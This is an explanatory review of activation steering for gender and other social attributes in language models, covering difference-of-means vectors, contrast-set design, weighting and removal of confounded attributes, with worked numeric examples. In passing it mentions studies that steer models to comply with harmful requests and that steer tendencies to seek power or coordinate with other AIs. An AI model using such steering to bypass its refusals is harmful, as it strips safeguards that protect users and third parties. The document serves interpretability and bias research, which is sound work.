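# Steering gender and other social attributes in language models with difference-of-means vectors

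## Language models, the residual stream and what counts as a social attribute

Activation steering changes a language model's output by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights learned in training. Researchers have used it to push models towards particular topics, moods and opinions. They have also used it to steer social attributes, which are socially meaningful properties of a person, such as gender, race, age or political leaning, as the model represents them. The most common version uses two groups of prompts that differ in the attribute, such as prompts about women and prompts about men. Researchers average the model's internal state over each group, subtract one average from the other, and add the resulting difference-of-means vector to the model's internal state on a new prompt. If this works, the text comes out more "female" or more "male".

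Why this should work at all depends on how a model carries information from the prompt to the next word.

### From a prompt to the next word

*Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) follows the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the …" through Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 128,256. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers.

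The embeddings pass through 32 layers, each with two parts. Self-attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token, so the numbers for the final "the" can reflect that a cat was sitting. A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron, then processes each token separately. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer, and it is 4,096 numbers long at every layer.

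At the top, the output layer turns the last token's activation into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, which the person running the model sets. In Ma's illustration, with $T = 1$, "mat" gets 70 percent and "floor" 20 percent. The odds are 3.5 to 1, and their natural logarithm, about 1.25, is the logit difference between the two words.

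Temperature widens or narrows that gap. At $T = 0.5$ the odds rise to about 12 to 1 and "mat" gets a little over 90 percent of the probability, while at $T = 2$ the odds fall to 1.9 to 1. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding, which people usually request by setting the temperature to zero). It adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the process for the next one (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

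Determinism, in the sense that matters for steering, is how concentrated the probabilities are on one answer. It is different from repeatability, which is whether a run gives the same output twice. Hardware quirks aside, greedy decoding picks "mat" every time, even if "mat" is only slightly more probable than "floor". A steering vector changes the logits, so it can make a model more or less deterministic without a change in temperature.

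### Why an added vector lasts

Layers in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, do not replace the activation they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the name residual stream to this running activation, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the final state as a plain sum:

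$$h_L = x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta h_\ell$$

where $x_{\text{embed}}$ is the token's embedding and $\Delta h_\ell$ is whatever layer $\ell$ contributed.

If a researcher adds a vector to the stream after layer 10, it becomes one more term in the sum, and the architecture has no built-in step that removes it. Layers 11 to 32 then read a stream that includes the new vector, so their own contributions change too. The change can also reach later words, because attention heads read from one token's stream and write into another's, as Elhage and colleagues describe. *Chaos in reason* (2026) makes the same point using calculus, noting that a small change $\delta$ leaves each block as $\delta$ plus the block's response to $\delta$, and that the first term is what lets a disturbance persist.

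Elhage and colleagues write that information stays in the stream "unless another layer actively deletes it", and they saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read. Later measurements suggest that the losses can be large. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied a 12-layer model built on the GPT-2 small design and found that a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths.

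*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked injected vectors layer by layer and found that their projection (how far the disturbed stream still extended along the injected direction) decayed roughly exponentially. Injections late in the model also failed to influence its output. The paper attributes this partly to the same decay, which is a little hard to reconcile with Oskin's figures, because a vector with fewer layers left to cross ought to decay less. Its other explanation, that too few layers remain to act on the vector, seems more convincing, since a direction can reach the output nearly intact without having had much effect on the way.

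### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis to explain why the average difference in activations between prompts about women and prompts about men should have a meaningful effect when added to the activations of a third prompt. The hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that the projection along a direction gives the strength of the concept. If gender has such a direction, moving an activation along it should change the gender and, ideally, little else. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) names this hypothesis as the idea its method builds on.

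The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that networks represent all their features linearly. Braun judges this almost certainly false of transformers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they use for addition along a spiral. The weak form holds only that *some* features are linear. Plenty of evidence supports it, including evidence about gender in Llama 2. But it is very hard to refute, because showing that one feature is or isn't linear doesn't settle whether others are.

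Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, a place in the model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. They use gender as one example of why this matters. One study they discuss looked at whether a direction turns "king" into "queen", and another looked at gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". Both are about "gender", but a direction that changes the gender of royal titles need not be related to assumptions about nurses.

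The survey also describes a model trained on the board game Othello, for which the choice of definition made a large difference. Linear classifiers trained on the model's activations to tell whether a square held a white or a black stone were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. Accuracy reached 99 percent when the researchers labelled the stones "mine" or "yours" instead, because the model represented that distinction linearly.

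Lee and colleagues point out that the mathematical results deriving linear directions from next-token prediction apply only to the last layer, while most steering is done in the middle layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count as the same representation.

According to Braun, an ideal steering direction would represent the same concept in every context, strengthen that concept smoothly as one moves along it, and leave other concepts unchanged. A direction that only partly meets these requirements is often good enough for steering. The last requirement is the main worry for social attributes, because gender tends to be entangled with other concepts. Braun notes that in older word representations, subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a result near "nurse".

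### From word pairs to contrast sets

The method began with that kind of arithmetic on word embeddings. Older word embeddings give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took embeddings trained on Google News and computed the differences for ten pairs, such as "she" minus "he" and "daughter" minus "son". They then extracted the first principal component, the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. The positions of occupations along the "she" minus "he" direction matched human stereotypes moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.51 against crowdworkers' ratings.

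The ten differences were not parallel, though, because words have other meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation), each pair has its own biases, and word counts are noisy. So Bolukbasi and colleagues combined several pairs, and most later work has had to do the same.

In 2023 researchers extended the idea from fixed word vectors to the activations of a running model. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which subtracts the activations on one prompt from those on another, such as "Hate" from "Love", and adds the difference to the model's activations as it processes a third prompt. With a wedding vector added at the most effective layer, more than 90 percent of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without the vector.

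A single pair of prompts can produce a steering vector, but that vector also carries every accidental difference between the two prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, published at a conference in 2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues observed that the single-pair technique did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Their version averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question and changes only the answer letter at the end, so the accidental differences should mostly cancel. Averaging can't cancel a difference that appears in every pair, and pairs that contrast gender may share many such differences.

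### Four things called "steering gender"

Papers on steering gender do not all steer the same thing, and the differences matter for what their results mean.

Some papers study the gender of a person described in the text. To capture the gender a model assigns to that person, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, gave models sentences about someone and asked which gender each sentence indicated. In half of the sentences, they replaced explicitly gendered words with neutral ones, leaving clues such as stereotypical adjectives. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) does something similar with first names, and finds that the occupation mentioned alongside a name interacts with how female or male the model represents the name as being.

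In Ma's experiments, by contrast, the gender belongs to a persona that the model adopts. The prompt assigns the model a male or female character, and the model then plays the dictator game, a standard experiment in which one person decides how much money to share with another. A female-minus-male vector is meant to change the gender of the character making that decision.

A third target is the gender that a model infers for its *user*, which is the hardest to define. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the activations of a Llama 2 chat model to identify the user's gender, with 94 percent accuracy. They then steered the model by pushing its activations along directions taken from probe weights rather than from differences of means. Steering with their best probes recognisably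 changed the answers to 93 percent of 30 questions, including one about how to style one's hair for a formal event.

The probe's accuracy was 94 percent, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) got 92 percent by predicting gender from the wording of the same conversations, without a language model. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the model represents its user's gender. The steering results are better evidence that the direction affects the model's output. But hair advice might change because the model now treats the user as a woman, or because the vector makes any text more feminine, and the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two.

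More recent work suggests that how the user's gender comes up also matters. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on introductions in which users either stated their demographic group or only hinted at it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), Holmov, Huang and colleagues trained similar probes on explicit statements alone. On Llama 3.1, the score (a measure of accuracy averaged over categories) fell from 0.99 on explicit statements to 0.43 on natural conversations.

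Holmov and colleagues also steered with difference-of-means vectors, for instance to shift a model's inference about its user from male to female. Applying the vectors to Llama 3.1's ordinary activations flipped 21 percent of its answers about its user, compared with 13 percent for a random vector. Applying them to a compressed representation trained for the purpose flipped 78 percent. These figures pool 13 attributes, so the rate for gender alone could be quite different, but they suggest that steering ordinary activations this way may only weakly affect what a model infers about its user.

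All three of these targets are properties of a person, so steering them requires an attribute vector, such as female minus male. To change the model's tendency to stereotype, which is a property of its behaviour, we need a bias vector, computed from stereotyped minus unstereotyped answers. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built bias vectors from BBQ, a collection of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. In one question, the police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model must identify the driver. The unsteered model picked David Li, but with the bias vector added, it answered that it could not tell.

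Their vectors point towards the *less* stereotyped answer, so the sign is the reverse of stereotyped minus unstereotyped. They also use the first principal component of the differences instead of the mean. The more important difference is that a good bias vector leaves everyone's gender unchanged, while an attribute vector changes it. An attribute vector may also leave the stereotypes fully in place, or even bring them out, since a model that now writes about a woman can use everything it associates with women.

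### One line from feminine to masculine

Almost all of this work assumes that gender runs along a single line from "female" to "male". Cyberey and colleagues call gender "contested and multifaceted" but treat it as one-dimensional as a simplification. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, argue that most research on gender bias in language technology recognises only men and women, conflates gender with sex and ignores sexual identities. Sometimes researchers use two categories because the available data do. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares models with US labour statistics that use two categories, and acknowledges that it therefore does not measure how models represent non-binary people or neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe").

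The line also cannot express both genders at once, or neither, because every step towards "female" is an equal step away from "male". A point near the middle could stand for a non-binary person, for someone whose gender the text never mentions, or for a mix of clues that cancel out. Zero is not necessarily neutral either. In the embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, the words "male" and "female" both fell on the female side.

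Chen and colleagues tried to include a non-binary category but dropped it because the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. They kept separate probes for male and female, so a result can still be read as "both" or "neither", which a single difference vector rules out. The models themselves may be part of the difficulty. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) found that the larger models it tested mostly tied "a man" and "a woman" to male and female sex characteristics, and that the largest model in each group did so more strongly than the smallest. A single axis may therefore be a fairly good description of how the models represent gender, even though it describes people badly.

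## Computing the difference-of-means vector

Computing a female-minus-male vector requires two groups of prompts, ordinary runs of the model, and simple arithmetic, but no training. Choosing the prompts is harder, because the vector contains every average difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to gender.

### From prompts to a vector

The researcher starts by writing two contrast sets, one of prompts marked as female and one of prompts marked as male. They run the unsteered model on each prompt and record its activation at one layer and one token position. Then they average the activations over each set and subtract the male average from the female one:

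$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{p \in D_F} h_\ell(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_M|}\sum_{p \in D_M} h_\ell(p)$$

Here $D_F$ and $D_M$ are the two contrast sets, $|D_F|$ and $|D_M|$ are the numbers of prompts in them, and $h_\ell(p)$ is the activation that prompt $p$ produces at layer $\ell$. The vector has the same dimension as the activations.

Three numbers are enough to see what the subtraction does. Suppose the female-marked prompts give (3, 1, 2), (2, 2, 1) and (4, 0, 3), and the male-marked prompts give (−1, 3, 2), (−2, 2, 3) and (0, 4, 1). The averages are (3, 1, 2) and (−1, 3, 2), so

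$$v = (3, 1, 2) - (-1, 3, 2) = (4, -2, 0).$$

The third number varies between 1 and 3 within both groups, but it averages 2 in each, so it cancels when we subtract the means. It might track something like sentence length. The second number is lower on average for the female prompts, so it doesn't cancel. That could be part of how the model represents gender, or it could be that the female prompts happened to mention work less often, and we can't tell which from the difference of means alone.

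The vector has a length as well as a direction, and papers differ in whether they keep the length. In the example, the length is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.47. Ogasawara and colleagues write the vector as this length times the unit vector (0.89, −0.45, 0), so a coefficient of α = 1 adds the whole difference between the two averages. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, discard the length and add α times the unit vector, so α = 1 would add less than a quarter as much to the activation in this example.

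Projecting the six prompts onto the direction shows how well it separates them. Braun projects onto a line through the overall average, which here is (1, 2, 2). The female prompts project to 2.24, 0.89 and 3.58, and the male ones to −2.24, −2.68 and −1.79. All six are on the expected side of zero, though the second female prompt is close to it. Plain averaging weights that prompt equally with the other two female prompts.

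### Matched pairs and unmatched groups

Many contrast sets consist of matched pairs, in which two prompts are identical apart from the attribute. Pairing the example prompts in the order listed gives the differences (4, −2, 0), (4, 0, −2) and (4, −4, 2). Their average is again (4, −2, 0), and pairing the prompts differently would give the same average, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages.

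The benefit of matching therefore comes from the prompts, not from the arithmetic. If every sentence about a female nurse is paired with the same sentence about a male nurse, nursing appears equally often in both groups and should largely cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. With unmatched groups, accidental differences shrink as the groups grow, roughly inversely with the square root of the number of prompts, but systematic differences do not. Kang and colleagues use both designs. To make answers shorter, they compare 540 prompts with the same prompts plus an instruction such as "Be concise". To make a model comply with harmful requests, they compare 260 harmful requests with 260 unrelated harmless ones, which inevitably differ in topic as well.

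Pairs also make it possible to check whether the differences point in a similar direction, by computing the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, the three pair differences have similarities of 1, 0.8 and 0.89 with the final vector. Braun computes these similarities for real steering vectors and takes a high average with little spread as a sign that the pairs share a direction. A wide spread means that the final vector averages differences that point in different directions.

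Sometimes there is no obvious opposite group. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common workaround: subtract the average over the full dataset from the average over the examples that show the behaviour. The paper presents this as a way to reduce the influence of the model's general biases. If the dataset contains only the two groups, the workaround gives the same direction with a shorter length. In the example, it gives (3, 1, 2) − (1, 2, 2) = (2, −1, 0), which is half the original vector. If the dataset also contains all kinds of other text, the workaround compares women with the average text, so the vector will partly represent the mention of any person.

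### Which token to read

Each token in a prompt has its own activation at each layer, so the researcher must also decide which tokens' activations to use. Kang and colleagues use only the activation at the last position before the model begins its answer, rather than averaging over the prompt. This is a natural choice because that activation can draw on the whole prompt.

The drawback is that the last token's activation also reflects what the model is about to write. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) use this deliberately in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, the published version of *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. They ask the model about each sentence's gender in one of 20 wordings and start the answer for it, for example with "The gender mentioned is". The last token then comes just before the model names a gender, so its activation should contain a strong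 gender signal. However, some of that signal may reflect the word "female" as the upcoming answer and have little to do with the person in the sentence.

The alternative is to average over many tokens. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) has the model complete each prompt, then runs it on the prompt and completion together to collect the activations. This seems better suited to attributes that show throughout a text, such as how a character speaks.

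For a short matched pair of prompts, averaging over all tokens mostly dilutes the difference between their activations. Attention doesn't use later tokens, so the activations are identical until the first word that differs. If that word is the fifteenth of 20 tokens, the first 14 contribute zero to the difference and only make the final vector shorter.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) provides some evidence on where the gender signal is located, although it studies search models, which read a whole document at once. The experiments used pairs of documents that differed in one gendered word and swapped activations between them one position at a time. The search score changed when the swap was at the gendered word or at a special token that some of these models use to summarise the document. Swaps at other words had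 essentially no effect. In one model with a summary token, the gendered words mattered less in later layers as the summary token came to matter more. If generating models behave similarly, an average over all tokens would include many positions with little information about gender.

Pooling all the tokens before averaging gives long prompts more weight, which can skew the vector if a few of them are unusual. Averaging within each prompt first gives every prompt equal weight.

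### Where the contrast comes from

Explicit gender words are the most direct source of contrast between prompts. *Training-Free Instruction TTS Gender Bias Calibration Using Model-Adaptive Steering* (2026) computes a vector for a speech generator from pairs of prompts, such as "A woman speaking with a warm tone", that share a template and a transcript and differ only in gender words. Even with such similar pairs, the paper describes its vector as a practical direction for steering and does not claim to have separated gender from associated meanings. Such vectors likely contain a lot of information about the words themselves, including which pronoun should follow.

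Gender terms can also be ambiguous. For example, "actor" can refer to a man or to anyone in the profession. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) had a language model write sentences with exactly one gender term, and they required at least one matching pronoun because of this ambiguity.

First names avoid explicit gender words, but they also carry information about ethnicity, age and class. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), which tested models as annotators and did not steer them, chose names from a dataset of more than 136,000 first names with ethnic associations estimated from voter records. Because many names are common in several groups, the researchers kept only those that a language model's embeddings placed closest to one group and furthest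 from the others. The final list had 20 male and 20 female names for each of five ethnic groups. Using a balanced list like this one to compute a gender vector would make ethnicity roughly cancel.

Names can also change a model's output in ways that seem unrelated to gender. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) measured what share of the variation in simulated credit decisions came from facts such as the applicant's savings or time in their job. Adding first names to the applications changed these shares by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while stating the applicant's gender changed them by at most 0.02. A vector computed from names could well include some of these extra effects.

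Gender-coded traits are a third source. The 2025 study by Cyberey and colleagues takes its sentences from a collection that ChatGPT wrote around adjectives stereotypically associated with women or men. The person's gender matches the stereotype in only some of the sentences. A vector computed from sentences like these will contain the stereotypes as well as gender, which helps in studying what a model associates with women but makes it harder to change only a character's gender.

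Researchers have also computed vectors from differences in writing style and dialect, which can reflect an attribute of the writer even when the text doesn't mention it. The resulting vector can represent something quite different from the attribute. *It's How You Ask* (2026) subtracted average activations on prompts in a style associated with men from those on prompts in a style associated with women. Adding the resulting vector made the model hedge more, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Hedging was evidently a large part of the difference between the two styles, so it would be hard to justify calling this a gender vector.

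For race, Cyberey and colleagues used two datasets. One pairs tweets in African American Language with human translations into the English that most white Americans speak, and the other contains machine-translated instructions. Translation keeps the topic roughly constant, but spelling, grammar and probably formality change with the dialect. The models also often linked a sentence to a racial group other than the one it was labeled with.

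Persona instructions, such as telling the model to answer as a woman, suit experiments like Ma's dictator game. A male persona makes a better contrast than no persona, because otherwise the vector will include the difference between playing a role and not playing one. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* uses prompts that induce or suppress a trait, then uses a second language model to discard completions that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. This filter could backfire for gender, because the completions a judge recognises as "female" may be the most stereotyped ones.

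Cyberey and colleagues' 2026 audit provides partial evidence of how much these choices matter, because they computed each vector twice from different sources. One gender vector came from the trait sentences. The other came from texts labeled with the writer's gender, which people had written as themselves or from the perspective of another racial identity. In four models, the cosine similarity between the two gender vectors was 0.86 to 0.97. The race vectors from dialect and from the identity texts were less similar, at 0.58 to 0.84, although the lowest figure is for vectors from different layers.

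Gender vectors from quite different texts can be nearly the same, which is reassuring. But both vectors came from the same extraction method, which sorts and weights the texts by the model's answers about gender, so some of the similarity may come from the method rather than the texts. The same comparison would be useful for vectors computed from plain averages, and for vectors from names and personas.

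### Prompts that are neither female nor male

Most female-minus-male vectors are computed without neutral prompts. Adding a neutral group shows how the female and male prompts both differ from neutral in the same way, which the two-way comparison leaves out. Suppose the neutral prompts in the earlier example average (1, 2, 4). Then female minus neutral is (2, −1, −2), and male minus neutral is (−2, 1, −2). Both have −2 in the third coordinate, so female minus male is 0 there.

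These two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.11, so they are almost perpendicular. They would point in opposite directions if gender ran along one line with neutral in the middle. The first two numbers in one vector are the negatives of those in the other, but the third is −2 in both because it separates gendered prompts of either kind from neutral ones. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels the third number, so in a model arranged like this, adding any multiple of (4, −2, 0) would not make a text properly neutral.

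One way to deal with the third group is to compute a separate vector for each comparison. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff do this for male with neutral, female with neutral, and male with female, using documents written in all three versions. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", the neutral document also contained the word "partner", which affected its match with the query. The same parts of the model carried both gender and this word matching, so the researchers warn that vectors from such pairs may not isolate gender, even though the pairs were closely matched.

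You et al. treat neutral as a separate category. For each of the three categories, they compare each neuron's activity on that category's sentences with its activity on the other two combined, and they assign a neuron to a category only if it scores highest there. They use this comparison to find individual neurons rather than to compute steering vectors, but it works for vectors too. In the example, subtracting the mean of the other two categories from the neutral mean gives (1, 2, 4) − (1, 2, 2) = (0, 0, 2), the part that the female-minus-male vector misses.

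Some of their neutral sentences were rewrites of the trait sentences that Cyberey and colleagues used. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced the gendered terms and got 96 of 100 test sentences right. In most of its mistakes, it removed too much rather than leaving a gendered word behind. The neutral text still contains words like "they" and "person", so it isn't quite the same as text in which gender never comes up.

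A third approach uses neutral prompts only to define a zero point, and it is part of the best-developed alternative to plain averaging.

### Weighting prompts by the model's answers

The formula at the start gives every prompt equal weight, including prompts that the model only weakly associates with a gender. Cyberey, Ji and Evans developed the weighted mean difference to fix this. Their method uses the model's output to measure how female or male a prompt is, so it needs no human labels.

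For each prompt, the method adds up the probability of female words as the next token ("she", "woman", "girl" and so on) and subtracts the probability of male words. The result is the disparity score:

$$s_p = P(\text{female} \mid p) - P(\text{male} \mid p)$$

It runs from −1, when the model is certain to answer with a male word, to 1, when it is certain to answer with a female one. Prompts with scores within 0.05 of zero count as neutral. The researchers sampled 800 prompts for each gender from the rest. They then subtracted the average neutral activation, $\bar h_0$, from every activation and took a weighted average within each group:

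$$\mu_F = \frac{\sum_{p \in D_F} |s_p|\,\bigl(h_\ell(p) - \bar h_0\bigr)}{\sum_{p \in D_F} |s_p|}$$

The same formula gives $\mu_M$ for the male group, and the vector comes from the difference between the two.

Suppose the disparity scores in the three-number example are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 for the female prompts, and −0.8, −0.8 and −0.4 for the male ones. The weighted vector is then (4.4, −2, 0) instead of (4, −2, 0). Prompts with scores closer to zero get less weight, which turns the direction by about two degrees.

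Subtracting the neutral average from both $\mu_F$ and $\mu_M$ does not change their difference, because the neutral average cancels. This offset can change the direction only if one rescales the two results separately before taking their difference. The neutral average is most clearly useful later, as the point on the line from which to measure how female or male a new activation is.

Cyberey and colleagues tested the method on eight chat models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. On 1,600 prompts not used to compute the vectors, they measured how strongly the projection onto each vector correlated with the disparity score. The correlation was stronger for the weighted vectors than for those computed by plain averaging. It was weaker for Llama 2 13B and the Qwen models, whose scores were less clearly grouped.

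This is an advantage if the goal is to predict or control how a model answers questions about gender. It is weaker evidence that the weighted vector represents gender better in general, because the vector is weighted by the same disparity scores used to judge it, so it should do better on that test.

The 2026 audit includes a more independent check, against American birth records. Cyberey and colleagues asked four models to complete "The gender of … is" with various first names in the blank. The correlation between a name's projection and the share of girls among babies given that name was 0.70 to 0.82. The 2025 study had found a similar pattern in prompts about people's jobs, which contained no gendered words apart from names. Feminine names projected to the female side, masculine names to the male side, and neutral names closest to zero. Neither test compared the weighted vector with a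 plain one, which might have done about as well.

Weighting should also make little difference when the disparity scores are similar in size. In most of the eight models, the scores clustered around −1, 0 and 1. Excluding the neutral prompts then leaves scores of nearly equal magnitude, so the weighted average is nearly the same as an ordinary average. The exception was the smallest Qwen model, with 1.8 billion parameters, whose scores formed a single broad peak. Weighting could help most in that model.

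Plain averaging was also fairly robust to the cutoff for neutral prompts. The researchers tried eight cutoffs from 0.01 to 0.3 and measured the bias that remained after steering with each vector. The remaining bias changed by less than 0.05 in every model with weighted vectors. Plain vectors left more bias at every cutoff, but the amount changed little in most models, though it changed by 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. For dialect, some models' scores leaned heavily towards one race, so the researchers had to sample the rarer scores more often before computing the vectors. Plain averaging would have needed the same correction.

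## Controlling for other differences between the prompts

Prompts meant to differ only in gender usually differ in other ways too. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building contrast sets automatically, lists length, syntax, shared wording, answer format and task framing as common confounds. Social attributes add more because they tend to correlate with one another. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) points out that a first name can also indicate religion, tribe or stage of life. If the women in the prompts are called Madison and the men Harold, the vector will partly encode age. It will partly encode occupation if the women are nurses and the men mechanics, and tone if the prompts about women are chattier.

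*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested how much a skewed mix of topics can weaken steering. The researchers built two datasets of equal size for ten concepts, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic. They computed vectors by subtracting an overall average, a method closely related to difference of means. With the skewed data, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The cosine similarity between the vector and the topic direction was 0.849, so the vector mostly represented the topic.

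Differences caused by the prompt format are easier to miss. Suppose every prompt describes someone and then asks, "Is this person a woman?" The answer is "yes" for all the female prompts and "no" for all the male ones, so the vector will also contain the difference between "yes" and "no". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a logic task, where the vector encoded a preference for one answer label.

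*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length under different answer formats. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels and about zero with the labels reversed. The effect was 5.49 when the model answered directly, so the vectors did contain some of the intended meaning. The effects of the meaning and the label probably cancelled out in the reversed format.

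### Balancing the prompts

Matched pairs control for most of these differences. To address the format problem, half of the pairs can use the question "Is this person a man?" instead, so that "yes" is the answer for each gender equally often.

Ma randomises the other variables instead. In each of 1,000 trials of the dictator game, Ma randomly assigns the character a gender and an age from 20 to 60. Ma also randomises whether the decision is presented as giving or taking money, and whether the character expects to meet the recipient. Because only chance connects gender with the other variables, the effects of those variables should average out in the difference of means.

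This works better with more trials. Ages drawn evenly from 20 to 60 have a standard deviation of about 12 years. With 500 trials per gender, the average ages of the two groups will typically differ by about nine months, which is negligible, but with 20 per gender they will typically differ by nearly four years.

Regrouping the same trials can also provide vectors for the other variables, but some of those vectors rest on much less data. Ma's formula for age compares 20-year-old characters with 40-year-old ones, and 1,000 trials spread over 41 ages leave only about 24 at each age. The share of women in two groups that small would typically differ by around 14 percentage points, so the age vector would include some of the gender difference by chance.

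Ma prefers randomising the other variables to holding them fixed because it gives the effect of gender averaged over those variables. A note in the paper treats the two approaches as equivalent, which is true only if gender changes the activation in the same way at every age. If all the characters were 30, the vector would describe the difference between 30-year-old women and men. It is unclear how much this matters for language models. In a text-to-image model, *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that the sum of a race vector and a gender vector had a cosine similarity above 0.87 with the vector computed directly for the combination, so the two attributes combined almost additively in that model.

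Matching and randomising can be combined. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, drawn from 15 names associated with Black Americans and 15 associated with white Americans. Credit score, income, loan and county varied only between pairs. This seems the best design for most purposes, because these details cancel exactly and the average still covers many kinds of applicant. But it can't separate race from whatever else the names convey, such as social class.

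### Subtracting other attributes

Even if the prompts are perfectly balanced, the model itself may connect the attributes. Ma gives the example of a model that conflates "female" with "younger" because the two often occur together in its training data. This can happen even if the prompts never mention age.

Ma's solution is a partial vector, which is the gender vector minus the part of it that lies along the age vector:

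$$v_{G|A} = v_G - \frac{\langle v_G, v_A\rangle}{\lVert v_A\rVert^2}\,v_A$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The squared length of the age vector is $\lVert v_A\rVert^2$.

The gender vector in the earlier example was (4, −2, 0). Suppose that the age vector, older minus younger, is (0, 2, 0). The dot product is 4 × 0 + (−2) × 2 + 0 × 0 = −4, and the squared length of the age vector is 4, so the fraction is −1. The partial vector is therefore

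$$(4, -2, 0) + (0, 2, 0) = (4, 0, 0).$$

The minus sign in the fraction means the raw gender vector also pointed towards "younger". Adding the partial vector to an activation changes only the activation's first number and leaves its projection on the age direction unchanged.

Applying the formula once for each attribute fails when the attributes are correlated. Suppose there is also a vector for job seniority, (0, 1, 1), which overlaps with age because older people tend to have more senior jobs. Subtracting the seniority part from the gender vector gives (4, −1, 1), and subtracting the age part from that gives (4, 0, 1). The dot product with the seniority vector is now 1, not 0, so removing age has put some seniority back.

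Instead, one has to find the combination of the age and seniority vectors that comes closest to the gender vector, and subtract the whole combination at once. If the columns of a matrix $B$ are the vectors to be removed, then

$$v_{G|\text{others}} = v_G - B\,(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top v_G.$$

This is the same calculation as in multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each variable with the others held constant. In the example, the best combination is −1 times the age vector plus 0 times the seniority vector, so the result is (4, 0, 0). Subtracting seniority and then age did not give this result. Subtracting age first does, but in general only the last attribute subtracted is sure to be fully removed.

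Ogasawara and colleagues ran into the same problem when they steered two traits at once, such as tendencies to seek power and to coordinate with other AIs, whose vectors had a correlation of 0.87. They set an activation to the desired level of one trait, then the other, and measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the other's setting. Across the strongly correlated pairs, this variation averaged 0.98 when they set the measured trait first, but only 0.36 when they set it second. A method that handled both traits jointly gave 0.83 in either order. This is worse than the result for a trait set second, but only one of the two traits can be set second.

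Strong correlations also make noise a bigger problem. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87, subtracting one from the other in this way leaves only about half of the original length, so any noise from the choice of prompts makes up a larger part of what remains.

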